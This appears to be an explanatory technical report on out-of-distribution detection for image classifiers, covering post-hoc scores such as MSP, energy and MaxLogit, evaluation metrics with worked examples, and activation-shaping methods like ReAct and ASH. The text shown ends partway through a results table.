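# Out-of-distribution detection for vision models: simple scores, activation shaping and their limits on real anomalies

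## What does out-of-distribution detection try to do, and how is it scored?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection tries to identify inputs that lie outside what a trained model learned to handle. In computer vision, the model is usually an image classifier, and the usual test bed is ImageNet-1k, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. A classifier trained on it assigns every picture to one of those classes because it has no "none of these" option. It will therefore return a class even for a Denison barb, an aquarium fish that is not among the classes, possibly with a high probability. An OOD detector should flag such an image so that a person or a fallback procedure can take over, while letting through pictures of the known classes, called in-distribution (ID) images. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give the standard reasons for wanting a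 detector: a diagnostic model may mistake an unknown disease for a known one, and a self-driving car should hand control to a human in a scene it cannot recognize.

### From an image to a score

Most classifiers have two parts. The backbone turns the image into features, a long list of numbers (2,048 in ResNet-50, a widely used network). A final layer then computes a weighted sum of the features for each class. This sum is the class's logit, and it has no fixed scale. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each one and dividing each result by the total. With three classes and logits of 4, 2 and 1, the probabilities are about 84%, 11% and 4%.

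Those probabilities must add up to one over the known classes, so all of the barb's probability goes to those classes. The exponential also exaggerates differences between logits. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) point out in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* that small additions to the logits can change the output a great deal. In the example, raising the top logit from 4 to 6 increases its probability from 84% to 98%.

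A detector computes one number per image, the score, and compares it with a threshold. The best-known score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which is the probability of the top class. MSP is a post-hoc score, meaning a fixed formula applied to a trained network without retraining it. In this report, a high score always means that the image looks ID, and the detector flags images that score below the threshold. Some papers reverse the sign and flag high scores instead, which is equivalent.

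The score and the threshold are separate choices. Researchers mostly work on the score, which ranks the images. Whoever deploys the detector has to pick the threshold, usually by deciding what share of in-distribution images may be wrongly flagged. They usually use only in-distribution data for this because nobody has a representative sample of all other images.

### What counts as out of distribution

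*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a large benchmark of detection methods, proposes a mathematical definition of out-of-distribution (OOD), which earlier papers had not given. Roughly, a distribution is OOD relative to a reference distribution if some region holds nearly all of its probability and almost none of the reference's. For example, photographs of cars are OOD relative to a data set of animals. Nobody can compute these probabilities for real photographs, so benchmarks use labels instead and count an image as OOD if it shows no object of any training class.

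That rule covers semantic shift, a change in what the picture shows. Covariate shift is a change in how known things look, such as blur or an unusual drawing style. In *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) define covariate shift as a change in P(X), the distribution of images, while P(C|X), the chance of each label given the image, stays the same. They define semantic shift as the reverse. Few real cases strictly fit this definition of semantic shift, since pictures of new classes tend to look new as well. Wang and colleagues note that both shifts occur together when an ImageNet model is tested on photographs from Places, a collection of scenes.

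Zhang and colleagues say a detector should not flag a blurry image of a known class, such as a dog, because the classifier should still recognise it. They also run a stricter test, "full-spectrum" detection, in which the detector must accept blurred or restyled images of known classes and still reject new classes. Every method they tried performed much worse on this test.

Near-OOD images closely resemble the training classes, and far-OOD images do not. In the first edition of the benchmark, *OpenOOD* (2022), near-OOD sets differed from the training data only in meaning, while far-OOD sets also had an obvious domain change. That works well for CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes such as airplane and bird, where other everyday objects are near and handwritten digits and textures are far. ImageNet's 1,000 classes are too varied for this division, so Zhang and colleagues grouped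 its OOD sets by how badly existing detectors did on them. "Near" on ImageNet therefore partly means "hard for existing detectors", so worse results on those sets are expected.

Industrial anomaly detection is a neighbouring field that is easy to confuse with OOD detection. It learns from normal examples, usually without class labels, and then looks for a defective patch on an otherwise familiar object. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) lists MVTec-AD and VisA as the field's standard data sets. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021), the field's methods often have to cope with a few unnoticed defects in the training data, whereas OOD detection assumes clean ID data.

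Open-set recognition has practically the same goal as OOD detection, which is to classify the known classes and reject the unknown, but researchers build the tests differently. In open-set recognition they typically split the classes of one data set into known and unknown, while in OOD detection they take the unknown inputs from other data sets. Wang and colleagues tried methods from each field on the other's tests and found that methods that did well on one field's tests tended to do well on the other's. Miyai and colleagues now treat open-set recognition as having merged into the harder cases of OOD detection. Failure detection still has a different aim, which is to flag wrong answers whether or not the input is OOD.

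### AUROC and FPR95 by hand

Accuracy is a poor measure of a detector. If 100 images in 10,000 are OOD, a detector that never flags an image is 99% accurate. Hendrycks and Gimpel raised this problem at the outset, and it is why researchers report other measures.

In a made-up example of nine images, the five ID images score 0.99, 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.55, and the four OOD images score 0.92, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.30.

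AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random ID image scores higher than a random OOD image. The curve plots the share of ID images accepted against the share of OOD images accepted as the threshold moves. The five ID images and four OOD images make 5 × 4 = 20 pairs. The ID images at 0.99 and 0.95 score higher than all four OOD images, those at 0.90 and 0.80 score higher than three each, and the one at 0.55 scores higher only than the OOD image at 0.30. The ID image therefore scores higher in 4 + 4 + 3 + 3 + 1 = 15 of the 20 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 75%. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%.

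The number of OOD images the detector wrongly accepts depends on the threshold. If it must accept at least four of the five ID images, the threshold is 0.80, and it also accepts one of the four OOD images (25%), the one that scored 0.92. If it must accept all five ID images, the threshold drops to 0.55, and it accepts three OOD images (75%). The lowest-scoring ID image has tripled the misses, although the ranking of the images has not changed.

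Researchers conventionally set the threshold to accept 95% of ID images. FPR95 is the share of OOD images accepted at that threshold, so lower is better. With 20 ID images, the threshold would be the nineteenth-highest ID score. FPR95 therefore depends heavily on the lowest-scoring ID images, while AUROC averages over every pair of one ID and one OOD image.

AUROC and FPR95 can also disagree on real data. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, ran 21 post-hoc scores on EVA02-L, a strong ImageNet classifier, and kept the best result for each test set and measure. On two of the sets, the best AUROC was nearly the same, at 83.3% and 84.2%, but the best FPR95 was 48.2% on one and 65.0% on the other. They also calculate that, for a fixed threshold, the standard error of FPR95 is at most 1/(2√n) for n OOD images, since each image is either wrongly accepted as in-distribution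 or not. With the 655 images in their set, that is just under two percentage points, too little to explain the 17-point gap in FPR95.

### Which class is "positive"?

The name FPR95 can confuse newcomers, who might expect an OOD image that the detector fails to flag to be called a miss. FPR stands for false positive rate, and the positive class here is ID, so that error counts as a false positive. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) is one of the papers that state this convention explicitly.

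Other papers use the same name for the reverse quantity. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) sets the threshold to catch a chosen share of the anomalies and reports the share of ID images wrongly flagged. For the nine made-up images, catching all four OOD images requires a threshold above 0.92, which flags three of the five ID images, or 60%. Accepting all five ID images gave 75%. Both figures are correct, but they measure different errors and should not share a column in a table. AUROC avoids the problem because it is the same whichever class counts as positive.

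*Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) calls the two versions FPR95-ID and FPR95-OOD, and notes that papers which cite one another switch between them without explanation. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (2023) reports the same inconsistency and finds that some papers never state which version they use. Recent benchmarks still differ, as *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), on medical imaging, calls OOD the positive class but sets its threshold on 95% of the ID data, while *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), on reinforcement learning, sets its threshold on the anomalies. Zhang and colleagues also count OOD as positive, so readers should check the definition before comparing their FPR figures with those of other papers. From here on, FPR95 means the share of OOD images accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of ID images.

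### What the numbers mean in use

Neither AUROC nor FPR95 depends on how common OOD images are. Whoever has to answer the alarms cares about exactly that.

AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, does take it into account. With OOD as the positive class, precision is the share of flagged images that are OOD, and recall is the share of OOD images that the detector flags. In the made-up example, a cut at 0.80 flags four images, including three of the four OOD images, so precision and recall are both 75%. AUPR summarises precision over all levels of recall.

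AUPR is limited because it depends on the mix of ID and OOD images in the test. Random guessing gives an AUPR roughly equal to the share of positives, so an AUPR means little without that baseline. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested a CIFAR-10 classifier against scene photographs and got an AUPR of 97% with OOD as positive and 89% with ID as positive. Guessing would have scored 67% in the first case and 33% in the second, so the higher AUPR doesn't indicate better detection. The AUROC was 95% in both cases.

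When OOD images are rare, most alarms can be false. In a stream of 10,000 images, of which 100 are OOD and 9,900 are ID, a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images wrongly flags the other 495, however good the score is. If FPR95 is 23%, the detector catches 77 of the OOD images and misses 23. That gives 572 alarms, of which about 13% are correct. At an FPR95 of 65%, EVA02-L's best result on the images of Rozumnyi and colleagues, the detector catches 35 OOD images and about 7% of the alarms are correct.

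If π is the fraction of images that are OOD, the fraction of alarms that are correct at this threshold is π(1 − FPR95) / [π(1 − FPR95) + 0.05(1 − π)]. The table gives a few values.

| FPR95 | 1% of images OOD | 10% OOD | 50% OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 17% | 69% | 95% |
| 23% | 13% | 63% | 94% |
| 65% | 7% | 44% | 88% |

In the top row, where OOD images make up 1% of the stream, five out of six alarms are false even for a detector that misses no OOD images, because the threshold rejects 5% of ID images. Moving the threshold to accept 99.5% of ID images would cut the false alarms from 495 to about 50, but it would also let more OOD images through, and FPR95 doesn't measure how many more. A test with equal numbers of ID and OOD images makes almost any detector look usable.

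The same arithmetic applies in neighbouring fields. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), on detecting AI-generated images, reports that at 1% prevalence only 13% of an ensemble's alerts would be correct, against 57% for a single detector with a much lower false-positive rate. In surveillance video, *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (2026) sets the threshold to catch 90% of anomalous frames. Even for detectors tested on the data set they were calibrated on, the median was 26,406 false alarms an hour at ten frames a second, or 36,000 frames an hour. This is an extreme case from a different task, but the false-alarm rate would have been hard to predict from a respectable ranking score.

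The false-alarm rate may not stay at 5% either. *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) shows that a single threshold produces different false-alarm rates for different ID classes, so the overall rate changes when the mix of classes changes. In the stream above, a rise from 5% to 6% adds 99 false alarms, which is more than the number of OOD images the better detector catches.

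### Natural anomalies and learned monitors

A natural anomaly here means an odd input that arose in the world or in ordinary data collection. This excludes objects pasted into a scene, rendered images and pictures optimised to fool a network. The images from Rozumnyi and colleagues qualify because they come from ImageNet's validation set, where the original annotators had given a known label to something outside the 1,000 classes. One of them shows the Denison barb, which was labelled as an electric ray. Ordinary benchmark photographs are a less clear case. A picture of a lake is natural, but it became an anomaly only because a researcher paired a collection of scenes with an ImageNet classifier.

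A learned monitor is a component, or the network itself, trained on outliers or errors to signal when an output should not be trusted. Outlier Exposure, for example, trains the network on real outlier images to spread its probability evenly over the classes when the input is an outlier.

A score can be fitted to data without being a learned monitor. A Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image's features lie from those typical of the known classes, allowing for how much these vary. Estimating the averages and the spread requires training images, but all of them are ID, so the distance counts as a post-hoc score. Tuning blurs the distinction a little, because many post-hoc scores have one or two settings, and Zhang and colleagues choose these on a small held-out set that includes OOD images. This uses some information from outliers, but it is still very different from training a network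 on them.

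## How does a score on the classifier's output work?

### Maximum softmax probability

If z₁ to z_K are an image's logits for K classes, the formula for MSP is

MSP = maxₖ exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Apart from the threshold, there is nothing to tune.

Hendrycks and Gimpel tested MSP in 2016 with classifiers for MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small pictures in 10 and 100 classes). Their OOD inputs included scene photographs from SUN, handwritten characters from Omniglot, printed characters from notMNIST, and random noise. The table gives some of the results.

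| Training data | OOD inputs | AUROC | Average top probability on OOD inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SUN scenes | 95% | 72% |
| CIFAR-100 | SUN scenes | 91% | 56% |
| CIFAR-100 | Gaussian noise | 88% | 77% |
| MNIST | Omniglot | 96% | 86% |
| MNIST | notMNIST | 85% | 92% |
| MNIST | Gaussian noise | 90% | 91% |

Softmax probabilities rank known images above unfamiliar ones well, but their values are badly misleading. The digit classifier put an average of 91% on its top class when the input was noise. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore warn against reading a softmax probability as a direct measure of confidence. MSP works as a detector only because known images tend to score higher still, so the threshold can't be set from an intuition about what "90% sure" means. The CIFAR-100 classifier was also more confident about noise than about scenes, which shows that inputs that look nothing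 like the training classes are not always easier to catch.

The problem persists in networks trained since 2016. *Generative Cross-Entropy* (2026) reports that, on some training runs, CIFAR-10 classifiers trained in the usual way still give very confident labels to photographs of house numbers (the SVHN data set). MSP's AUROC averaged 88.2%, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points across runs that differed only in their random seed. A different training loss raised the average to 94.3% with the same scoring formula, so the quality of the score depends a good deal on how the network was trained.

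### Why a network can be confident about an unknown image

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 10 to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator by e¹⁰, which cancels, so the probabilities stay the same. An OOD image can therefore get a high MSP if it resembles one class more than the others, even if it resembles none of them much. *ViM Out of Distribution With Virtual Logit Matching* (2022) gives the example of a model that confidently classifies a crab as "clapping".

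Ordinary training does nothing to prevent this. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct class. Every training image belongs to one of the classes, so the loss never penalizes a confident answer about an image that belongs to none of them.

The table uses three made-up images to show what the softmax discards. Its last column is the log-sum-exp, log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), which is always a little above the largest logit.

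| Logits | MSP | Largest logit | Log-sum-exp |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 0) | 0.787 | 2 | 2.24 |
| (12, 10, 10) | 0.787 | 12 | 12.24 |
| (12, 12, 0) | 0.500 | 12 | 12.69 |

MSP doesn't separate the first two images, while the other two measures differ by ten units between them. This difference helps only if ID images produce larger logits than OOD images. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) shows a real pair of images for which this holds. A CIFAR-10 classifier gave a CIFAR-10 test image an MSP of 1.0 and an image of a house number an MSP of 0.99, but the log-sum-exps were 11.19 and 7.11.

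### ODIN: a softer softmax and a nudged image

*Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) introduced ODIN, which still uses the maximum softmax probability but makes two changes before computing it.

The first is to divide every logit by a temperature T:

S(x; T) = maxₖ exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

At T = 1, classes far below the top contribute almost nothing to the softmax sum. At a very high T, exp(z/T) is approximately 1 + z/T, and the score becomes roughly (1/K)[1 + (z_max − z_mean)/T]. It then ranks images by how far the top logit is above the mean logit, so the gaps to weaker classes count too. This can reverse the order of two images. At T = 1, logits of (10, 9, 0) give an MSP of 0.73 and logits of (3, 1, 1) give 0.79, but at T = 1,000 the first image scores higher because its top logit is 3.67 above its mean, compared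 with 1.33 for the second. The score still doesn't depend on the overall level of the logits, so (2, 0, 0) and (12, 10, 10) tie at any temperature.

The second change is to the image. ODIN computes how the logarithm of the score changes with each pixel, then moves every pixel a small step ε in the direction that raises it:

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ log S(x; T))

ODIN's pixel step does the opposite of an adversarial attack, which usually changes the pixels to lower the probability of the correct class. Liang, Li and Srikant found that the step can raise the score of ID images more than that of OOD images. It gives the detector information about how steeply the output changes around the image, which the logits of the original image don't contain. It also requires a forward pass, a backward pass and a second forward pass through the network. In *IGEOOD*, Gomes, Alberge and colleagues (2022) separate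 the two halves of ODIN because a user who receives only a model's outputs can apply the temperature, but the pixel step requires the model's gradients.

The published gains were large but uneven. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and crops from TinyImageNet as OOD data, FPR95 fell from 34.7% to 4.3% on a DenseNet, but only from 38.9% to 23.4% on a Wide ResNet. With CIFAR-100 as ID data and resized scene photographs as OOD data, it fell from 83.3% to 44.0% on a DenseNet.

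Those results also relied on knowing what the OOD images would look like. For each OOD data set, the researchers held out 1,000 images, tried ten temperatures from 1 to 1,000 and 21 step sizes from 0 to 0.004, and used the best combination on the remaining images. They say the choice of OOD images for tuning appears to matter little. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) nevertheless left ODIN out of its main comparison, because a deployed detector will encounter anomalies it wasn't tuned on.

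### The energy score

Liu, Owens and colleagues use the log-sum-exp directly. They call its negative the free energy, a term from thermodynamics, so the score is the negative energy:

−E(x) = T · log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

This restores the overall level of the logits, which MSP discards. At T = 1, an identity links the two scores: log MSP = z_max − log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). For the logits (2, 0, 0), that is 2 − 2.24 = −0.24, the logarithm of 0.787. Both terms on the right tend to be larger for ID images, so subtracting one from the other removes much of the difference between ID and OOD. In the real pair above, the subtraction shrinks a gap of about four units to 0.01.

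On a CIFAR-10 Wide ResNet, replacing MSP with energy reduced average FPR95 across six OOD data sets from 51.0% to 33.0%. Average AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%, and it fell on textures (88.5% to 85.2%) and house numbers (91.9% to 91.0%). The 18-point drop in FPR95 therefore reflects a change around one threshold much more than a change in the whole ranking. On CIFAR-100, FPR95 fell from 80.4% to 73.6%, so nearly three in four OOD images were still accepted as in-distribution.

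Energy needs no tuning in practice. Liu, Owens and colleagues tried temperatures up to 1,000, found that higher ones made detection worse, and recommend T = 1. This is probably because the score approaches a constant plus the average logit at high temperatures, so the top logit counts no more than the others. Even without tuning, energy did slightly better than ODIN in their comparison, with an FPR95 of 33.0% against 35.7% on CIFAR-10 and 73.6% against 74.6% on CIFAR-100.

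Liu and colleagues also argue that energy has a theoretical advantage because it is aligned with the probability density of the inputs. One can define a density proportional to exp(−E(x)), which is high for images with a high score by definition, but ordinary training doesn't force this density to match the real one. Adding a constant to all of an image's logits leaves the cross-entropy loss unchanged but shifts the energy by the same amount. Liu and colleagues do show that each training step pushes the correct class's logit up and the others down. This makes a high log-sum-exp on ID images plausible, but the loss doesn't guarantee it, so it has to be checked on each network. Other methods now commonly build on the score. The activation-shaping method ASH, for example, applies it to altered features.

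### MaxLogit and large label sets

MSP has another weakness, which hardly shows on CIFAR-10 because its ten classes are easy to tell apart. ImageNet has many classes that look alike, so a classifier may recognise a kind of animal and still split the probability among several similar classes. The image then gets a low MSP even though the animal is familiar. In the table of made-up images, (12, 12, 0) has a lower MSP than (2, 0, 0), although its top logit is six times as large. In one example from *In or Out?*, a 2023 study of ImageNet test sets, the MSP threshold that accepts 95% of ID images is 38% for both classifiers.

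Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues therefore proposed using the largest logit on its own:

MaxLogit = maxₖ zₖ

The maximum logit score needs no tuning. It uses only the top class's logit, so a second strong class doesn't lower it as it would lower the maximum softmax probability (MSP). The energy score equals the largest logit minus log MSP, so if two images have the same top logit, the one the classifier is less confident about gets the higher energy score. With 1,000 classes, the −log MSP term can add up to log 1,000, or about 6.9.

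The benefit appeared only at scale. In an earlier version of the paper, average AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 90.08% for MSP and 90.22% for MaxLogit. With ResNet-50 classifiers and several OOD sets, the published averages rose from 84.6% to 87.2% on ImageNet and from 76.0% to 85.8% on Places365, a collection of scenes in 365 categories. Part of the second gain came from artificial images. AUROC on computer-generated blobs jumped from 72% to 98%, but on photographs of 69 scene categories missing from the training data it went from 61% to 64%. (The paper uses the reverse definition of FPR95, so only its AUROC figures are comparable with the others here.)

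For a harder test, they built Species, a set of more than 700,000 photographs from the nature website iNaturalist. It covers over a thousand species that are missing from ImageNet-21K, the full collection of roughly 22,000 classes from which ImageNet-1k comes. They built it partly in response to claims that Vision Transformers (ViTs) trained on ImageNet-21K had made OOD detection easy. Those claims were based on tests with CIFAR-10, but over 1,000 classes in ImageNet-21K overlap with CIFAR-10's, so the training data had often included the "unknown" objects. The next table gives AUROC for MSP, then MaxLogit, on three networks trained on a cleaned version of ImageNet-21K.

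| Group of species | ResNet | ViT | MLP-Mixer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amphibians | 40.1 → 48.3 | 41.3 → 49.0 | 42.7 → 50.1 |
| Fish | 40.6 → 55.5 | 41.2 → 53.6 | 41.8 → 53.4 |
| Mammals | 45.0 → 50.0 | 47.6 → 47.5 | 48.1 → 46.3 |
| Fungi | 66.0 → 76.8 | 63.9 → 76.1 | 63.7 → 76.4 |
| Microorganisms | 76.3 → 82.4 | 69.3 → 81.0 | 72.7 → 84.9 |
| Mean of all ten groups | 54.6 → 63.2 | 53.7 → 61.9 | 54.7 → 62.5 |

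MaxLogit scored about eight points higher than MSP on average with each network. Hendrycks and colleagues write that it beat MSP on every test set, but their figures show it doing slightly worse on mammals with two of the three networks. More importantly, MSP was worse than guessing for amphibians and fish, so the classifiers tended to be more confident about the unknown species than about their own validation images. MaxLogit raised the results for these groups only to around 50%. The three architectures performed about equally, so the transformer had no special advantage once the overlap was gone.

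MaxLogit also suits photographs that show several known objects. Classifiers for such images score each class separately, without a softmax, and applying a softmax makes a picture with two clear objects look uncertain. With PASCAL VOC, a set of such photographs, as ID data, AUROC was 74.2% for MSP and 90.9% for MaxLogit. With MS-COCO, a similar set, it was 70.7% and 90.3%. Averaging the logits gave only 47.9% on PASCAL VOC and 55.5% on MS-COCO, which is consistent with the failure of energy at high temperatures.

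### GEN: the shape of the remaining probability

MaxLogit and energy need the logits, but a company that sells access to a classifier may expose only the probabilities. In *GEN*, Liu, Lochman and Zach (2023) looked for a better score that uses only those probabilities. MSP ignores how the probability outside the top class is distributed. Shannon entropy, the standard measure of spread, takes this into account but has rarely helped much. *Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) found no significant advantage over MSP on ordinary, overconfident networks. In the house-number test of *Generative Cross-Entropy*, entropy scored 88.4% and MSP 88.2%, while changing the training loss made a far larger difference.

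GEN replaces Shannon entropy with a more sensitive measure:

GEN = −Σₘ pₘ^γ (1 − pₘ)^γ, summed over the M largest probabilities, with γ between 0 and 1

Suppose two images both have a top probability of 0.99. In the first, the remaining 0.01 goes to a single class, and in the second it is split equally among ten. MSP is 0.99 for both, while Shannon entropy is 0.056 for the first and 0.079 for the second. With γ = 0.1, GEN is −1.26 for the first and −5.64 for the second. The small exponent turns tiny probabilities into much larger terms, so spreading even a little probability over several classes lowers the score a lot.

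That sensitivity is also why GEN keeps only the top M classes. When γ = 0.1, a class with a probability of one in a million adds about 0.25 to the sum. Nine hundred such classes would add about 226, and meaningless variation among them would decide the score. Both γ and M are adjustable, and DEEL's *Generalized Entropy*, a tutorial on the method, gives 0.1 as the originally proposed value of γ. No choice of γ or M recovers the level of the logits, so GEN gives (2, 0, 0) and (12, 10, 10) the same score.

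Liu, Lochman and Zach tested GEN on six ImageNet classifiers and report an average AUROC at least 3.5% better than that of the competing post-hoc scores. In their results for one network, a Swin transformer, the difference between GEN and energy varies by data set.

| OOD data set | AUROC, energy → GEN | FPR95, energy → GEN |
|---|---|---|
| OpenImage-O | 91.2 → 94.7 | 26.9 → 22.6 |
| Textures | 82.8 → 89.4 | 51.6 → 41.0 |
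| iNaturalist | 95.2 → 97.3 | 15.5 → 11.6 |
| ImageNet-O | 82.0 → 84.5 | 45.9 → 54.0 |

GEN ranked images better overall on ImageNet-O, whose images were chosen because they fool classifiers, but it accepted more of them as ID at the usual threshold. *In or Out?* shows that some images in OpenImage-O and ImageNet-O contain ID objects, so gains on these sets may change once the sets are cleaned.

### LogitGap, a score from 2025

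Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, start from a plot of sorted logits. They used CLIP, a model that matches images with text, so that each logit measures how well an image fits a class name. ID and OOD images had similar average logits, but ID images had a higher top logit and lower ones elsewhere. Their score, LogitGap, measures this difference over the N largest logits:

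LogitGap = z₁ − average of z₂ to z_N, with the logits sorted from largest to smallest

This score keeps the raw size of the gap between the largest logit and the others, which the softmax in MSP compresses. Its only setting is N, the number of largest logits it uses. A small N excludes irrelevant classes, whose logits are mostly noise, but it also lets similar classes shrink the gap. For an image with logits of 12, 11 and 11 and zeros for the other 997 classes, the gap is 1 when N = 3 and almost 12 when N covers all classes. To choose N without real OOD images, the method takes at most 100 ID images, creates artificial outliers by mixing their features and adding noise, and picks the N that best separates the two groups.

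In the reported tests with CLIP, LogitGap outperformed MSP, MaxLogit and energy, with ImageNet classes as ID data and NINCO, ImageNet-OOD and ImageNet-O as OOD data. It also improved on existing scores for ordinary classifiers trained with cross-entropy. The proof that it is superior to MSP is limited because it requires a softmax temperature above 2(K − 1), where K is the number of classes. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes that is 1,998, whereas plain MSP uses 1. At such high temperatures, MSP already ranks images almost exactly by the gap between the top logit and the average, as in ODIN. LogitGap over all classes is therefore close to this older idea, and the new part is restricting it to the top N classes.

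Liang, Hou and colleagues also say that with CLIP, MSP generally separates ID from OOD images better than MaxLogit does. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues found the opposite on ImageNet classifiers. The level of the logits apparently carries less information in CLIP, so a ranking of these scores on one kind of model may not hold on another.

### What the final layer leaves out

All of these formulas use the logits, so they miss any information that the final layer discards. In ResNet-50, that layer reduces 2,048 features to 1,000 weighted sums, so the features can change in at least 1,048 independent directions without changing any logit. If the features of an unusual image differ from those of a familiar one only in those directions, both images get the same MSP, energy, MaxLogit, GEN and LogitGap scores. ODIN's pixel step is a partial exception because it uses gradients from the whole network.

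Researchers disagree about how much is lost in practice. Liu, Lochman and Zach justify using probabilities alone by citing the neural collapse hypothesis, which holds that a trained classifier's features contain very little that the logits don't. The results of *ViM Out of Distribution With Virtual Logit Matching* suggest that the features do add useful information. ViM combines energy with a measure of how much of an image's feature vector lies outside the main directions of the training data. On BiT, a large ResNet, it reached an average AUROC of 90.9% over four OOD data sets, 4% ahead of the best competing method.

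## How does activation shaping work, and where does it stop working?

Unlike ViM, activation shaping alters the features just before the final layer and then computes an ordinary score, usually energy, from the new logits. With ResNet-50 as the classifier, this can more than halve the share of OOD photographs mistaken for in-distribution ones, but with a vision transformer it can rank images much worse than random guessing.

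### ReAct and DICE

Each number in the feature vector is an activation. In ResNet-50 the activations are never negative, because they come from a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero.

ReAct (Sun, Guo and Li, 2021) rests on the observation that OOD images often trigger abnormally large activations, which make the network overconfident (Guglielmo and Masana, 2026, *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*). ReAct caps activations at a threshold set from the training images, typically the 90th percentile of their activations. This lowers the logits a lot for an image whose logits depend on a few huge activations, but only a little for most familiar images.

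DICE (Sun and Li, 2022) instead edits the weights of the final layer. For each class, it uses ID images to estimate which features contribute most to the logit, keeps their weights and sets the rest to zero. Features that normally contribute little to a class's logit then can't raise it.

### ASH step by step

ReAct and DICE both need ID data to set themselves up. Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues (2022), in *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, proposed a cruder operation that needs none. Their method, ASH, treats each image as follows:

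1. Find the p-th percentile of the image's own activations. With p = 90, this is the value that 90% of them fall below.
2. Set every activation below that value to zero.
3. Adjust the survivors. ASH-P leaves them alone. ASH-B sets them all to one constant, the sum of the original activations divided by the number of survivors. ASH-S multiplies them by exp(s₁/s₂), where s₁ is the sum of the activations before pruning and s₂ is the sum after it.
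4. Pass the result to the final layer and compute the energy score.

Two made-up vectors of ten activations show what the versions do. Both sum to 12, and ASH keeps the top two entries of each.

| | Spiked vector | Flat vector |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | 5, 4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.4, 0.4, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 1.5, 1.4, 1.3, 1.2, 1.2, 1.1, 1.1, 1.1, 1.1, 1.0 |
| Sum of the top two | 9 | 2.9 |
| Survivors under ASH-P | 5, 4 | 1.5, 1.4 |
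| Survivors under ASH-B | 6, 6 | 6, 6 |
| ASH-S factor | exp(12/9) ≈ 3.8 | exp(12/2.9) ≈ 63 |
| Survivors under ASH-S | 19, 15 | 94, 88 |

Pruning alone leaves the spiked vector with three quarters of its total and the flat one with a quarter. ASH-S more than reverses this gap, so the flat vector ends up with the larger total. ASH-B removes the difference in size, so two images with the same original total can be distinguished only by the positions of their remaining activations.

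Multiplying the features by a factor multiplies the logits by the same factor, except for a small constant (the bias) that the final layer adds to each. The scaled logits are large enough that their log-sum-exp nearly equals the largest one, so the ASH-S score is close to the factor times the top logit of the pruned features. An image scores high if it has a strong top logit and evenly spread activations.

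The toy example exaggerates the effect, since real images differ much less in how concentrated their activations are. Suppose the activations follow a bell curve with negative values replaced by zero, and the curve's mean equals its standard deviation for ID images and 0.91 times it for OOD images. If ASH-S keeps the top 15%, the scaling factor is about 17 for ID images and 15 for OOD images. A gap of this size can still change the ranking of many images whose top logits are close.

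The factor helps only if ID images have flatter vectors than OOD images. ReAct's observation of abnormally large OOD activations suggests that they do. *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) provides further evidence by plotting the ratio s₁/s₂ for ImageNet (ID) and iNaturalist (OOD) images. The ImageNet images had clearly larger ratios, and hence flatter vectors.

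This also explains why ReAct and ASH can both move the flat image ahead of the spiked one, even though ReAct cuts the largest activations and ASH removes the smallest. With a cap of 2, ReAct would reduce the spiked vector's sum from 12 to 7 and leave the flat one unchanged, while ASH-S raises the flat image's score.

However, ID images do not always have flatter activations than OOD images. Guglielmo and Masana sorted each image's activations by size, then averaged the values at each rank across images. With a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, OOD images had higher values than ID images at the top ranks and lower values at the bottom, as ReAct assumes. The pattern was reversed with a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10.

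### The results of 2022

Djurisic and colleagues tested ASH on ImageNet classifiers with four OOD sets: iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures. The table gives averages over the four. MobileNet is a smaller convolutional network designed for phones.

| Method | ResNet-50 FPR95 | ResNet-50 AUROC | MobileNet FPR95 | MobileNet AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 66.95 | 81.99 | 73.51 | 79.00 |
| Energy | 58.41 | 86.17 | 62.39 | 84.91 |
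| ReAct | 31.43 | 92.95 | 45.02 | 89.47 |
| DICE | 34.75 | 90.77 | 41.92 | 89.60 |
| DICE + ReAct | 27.25 | 93.40 | 31.64 | 92.68 |
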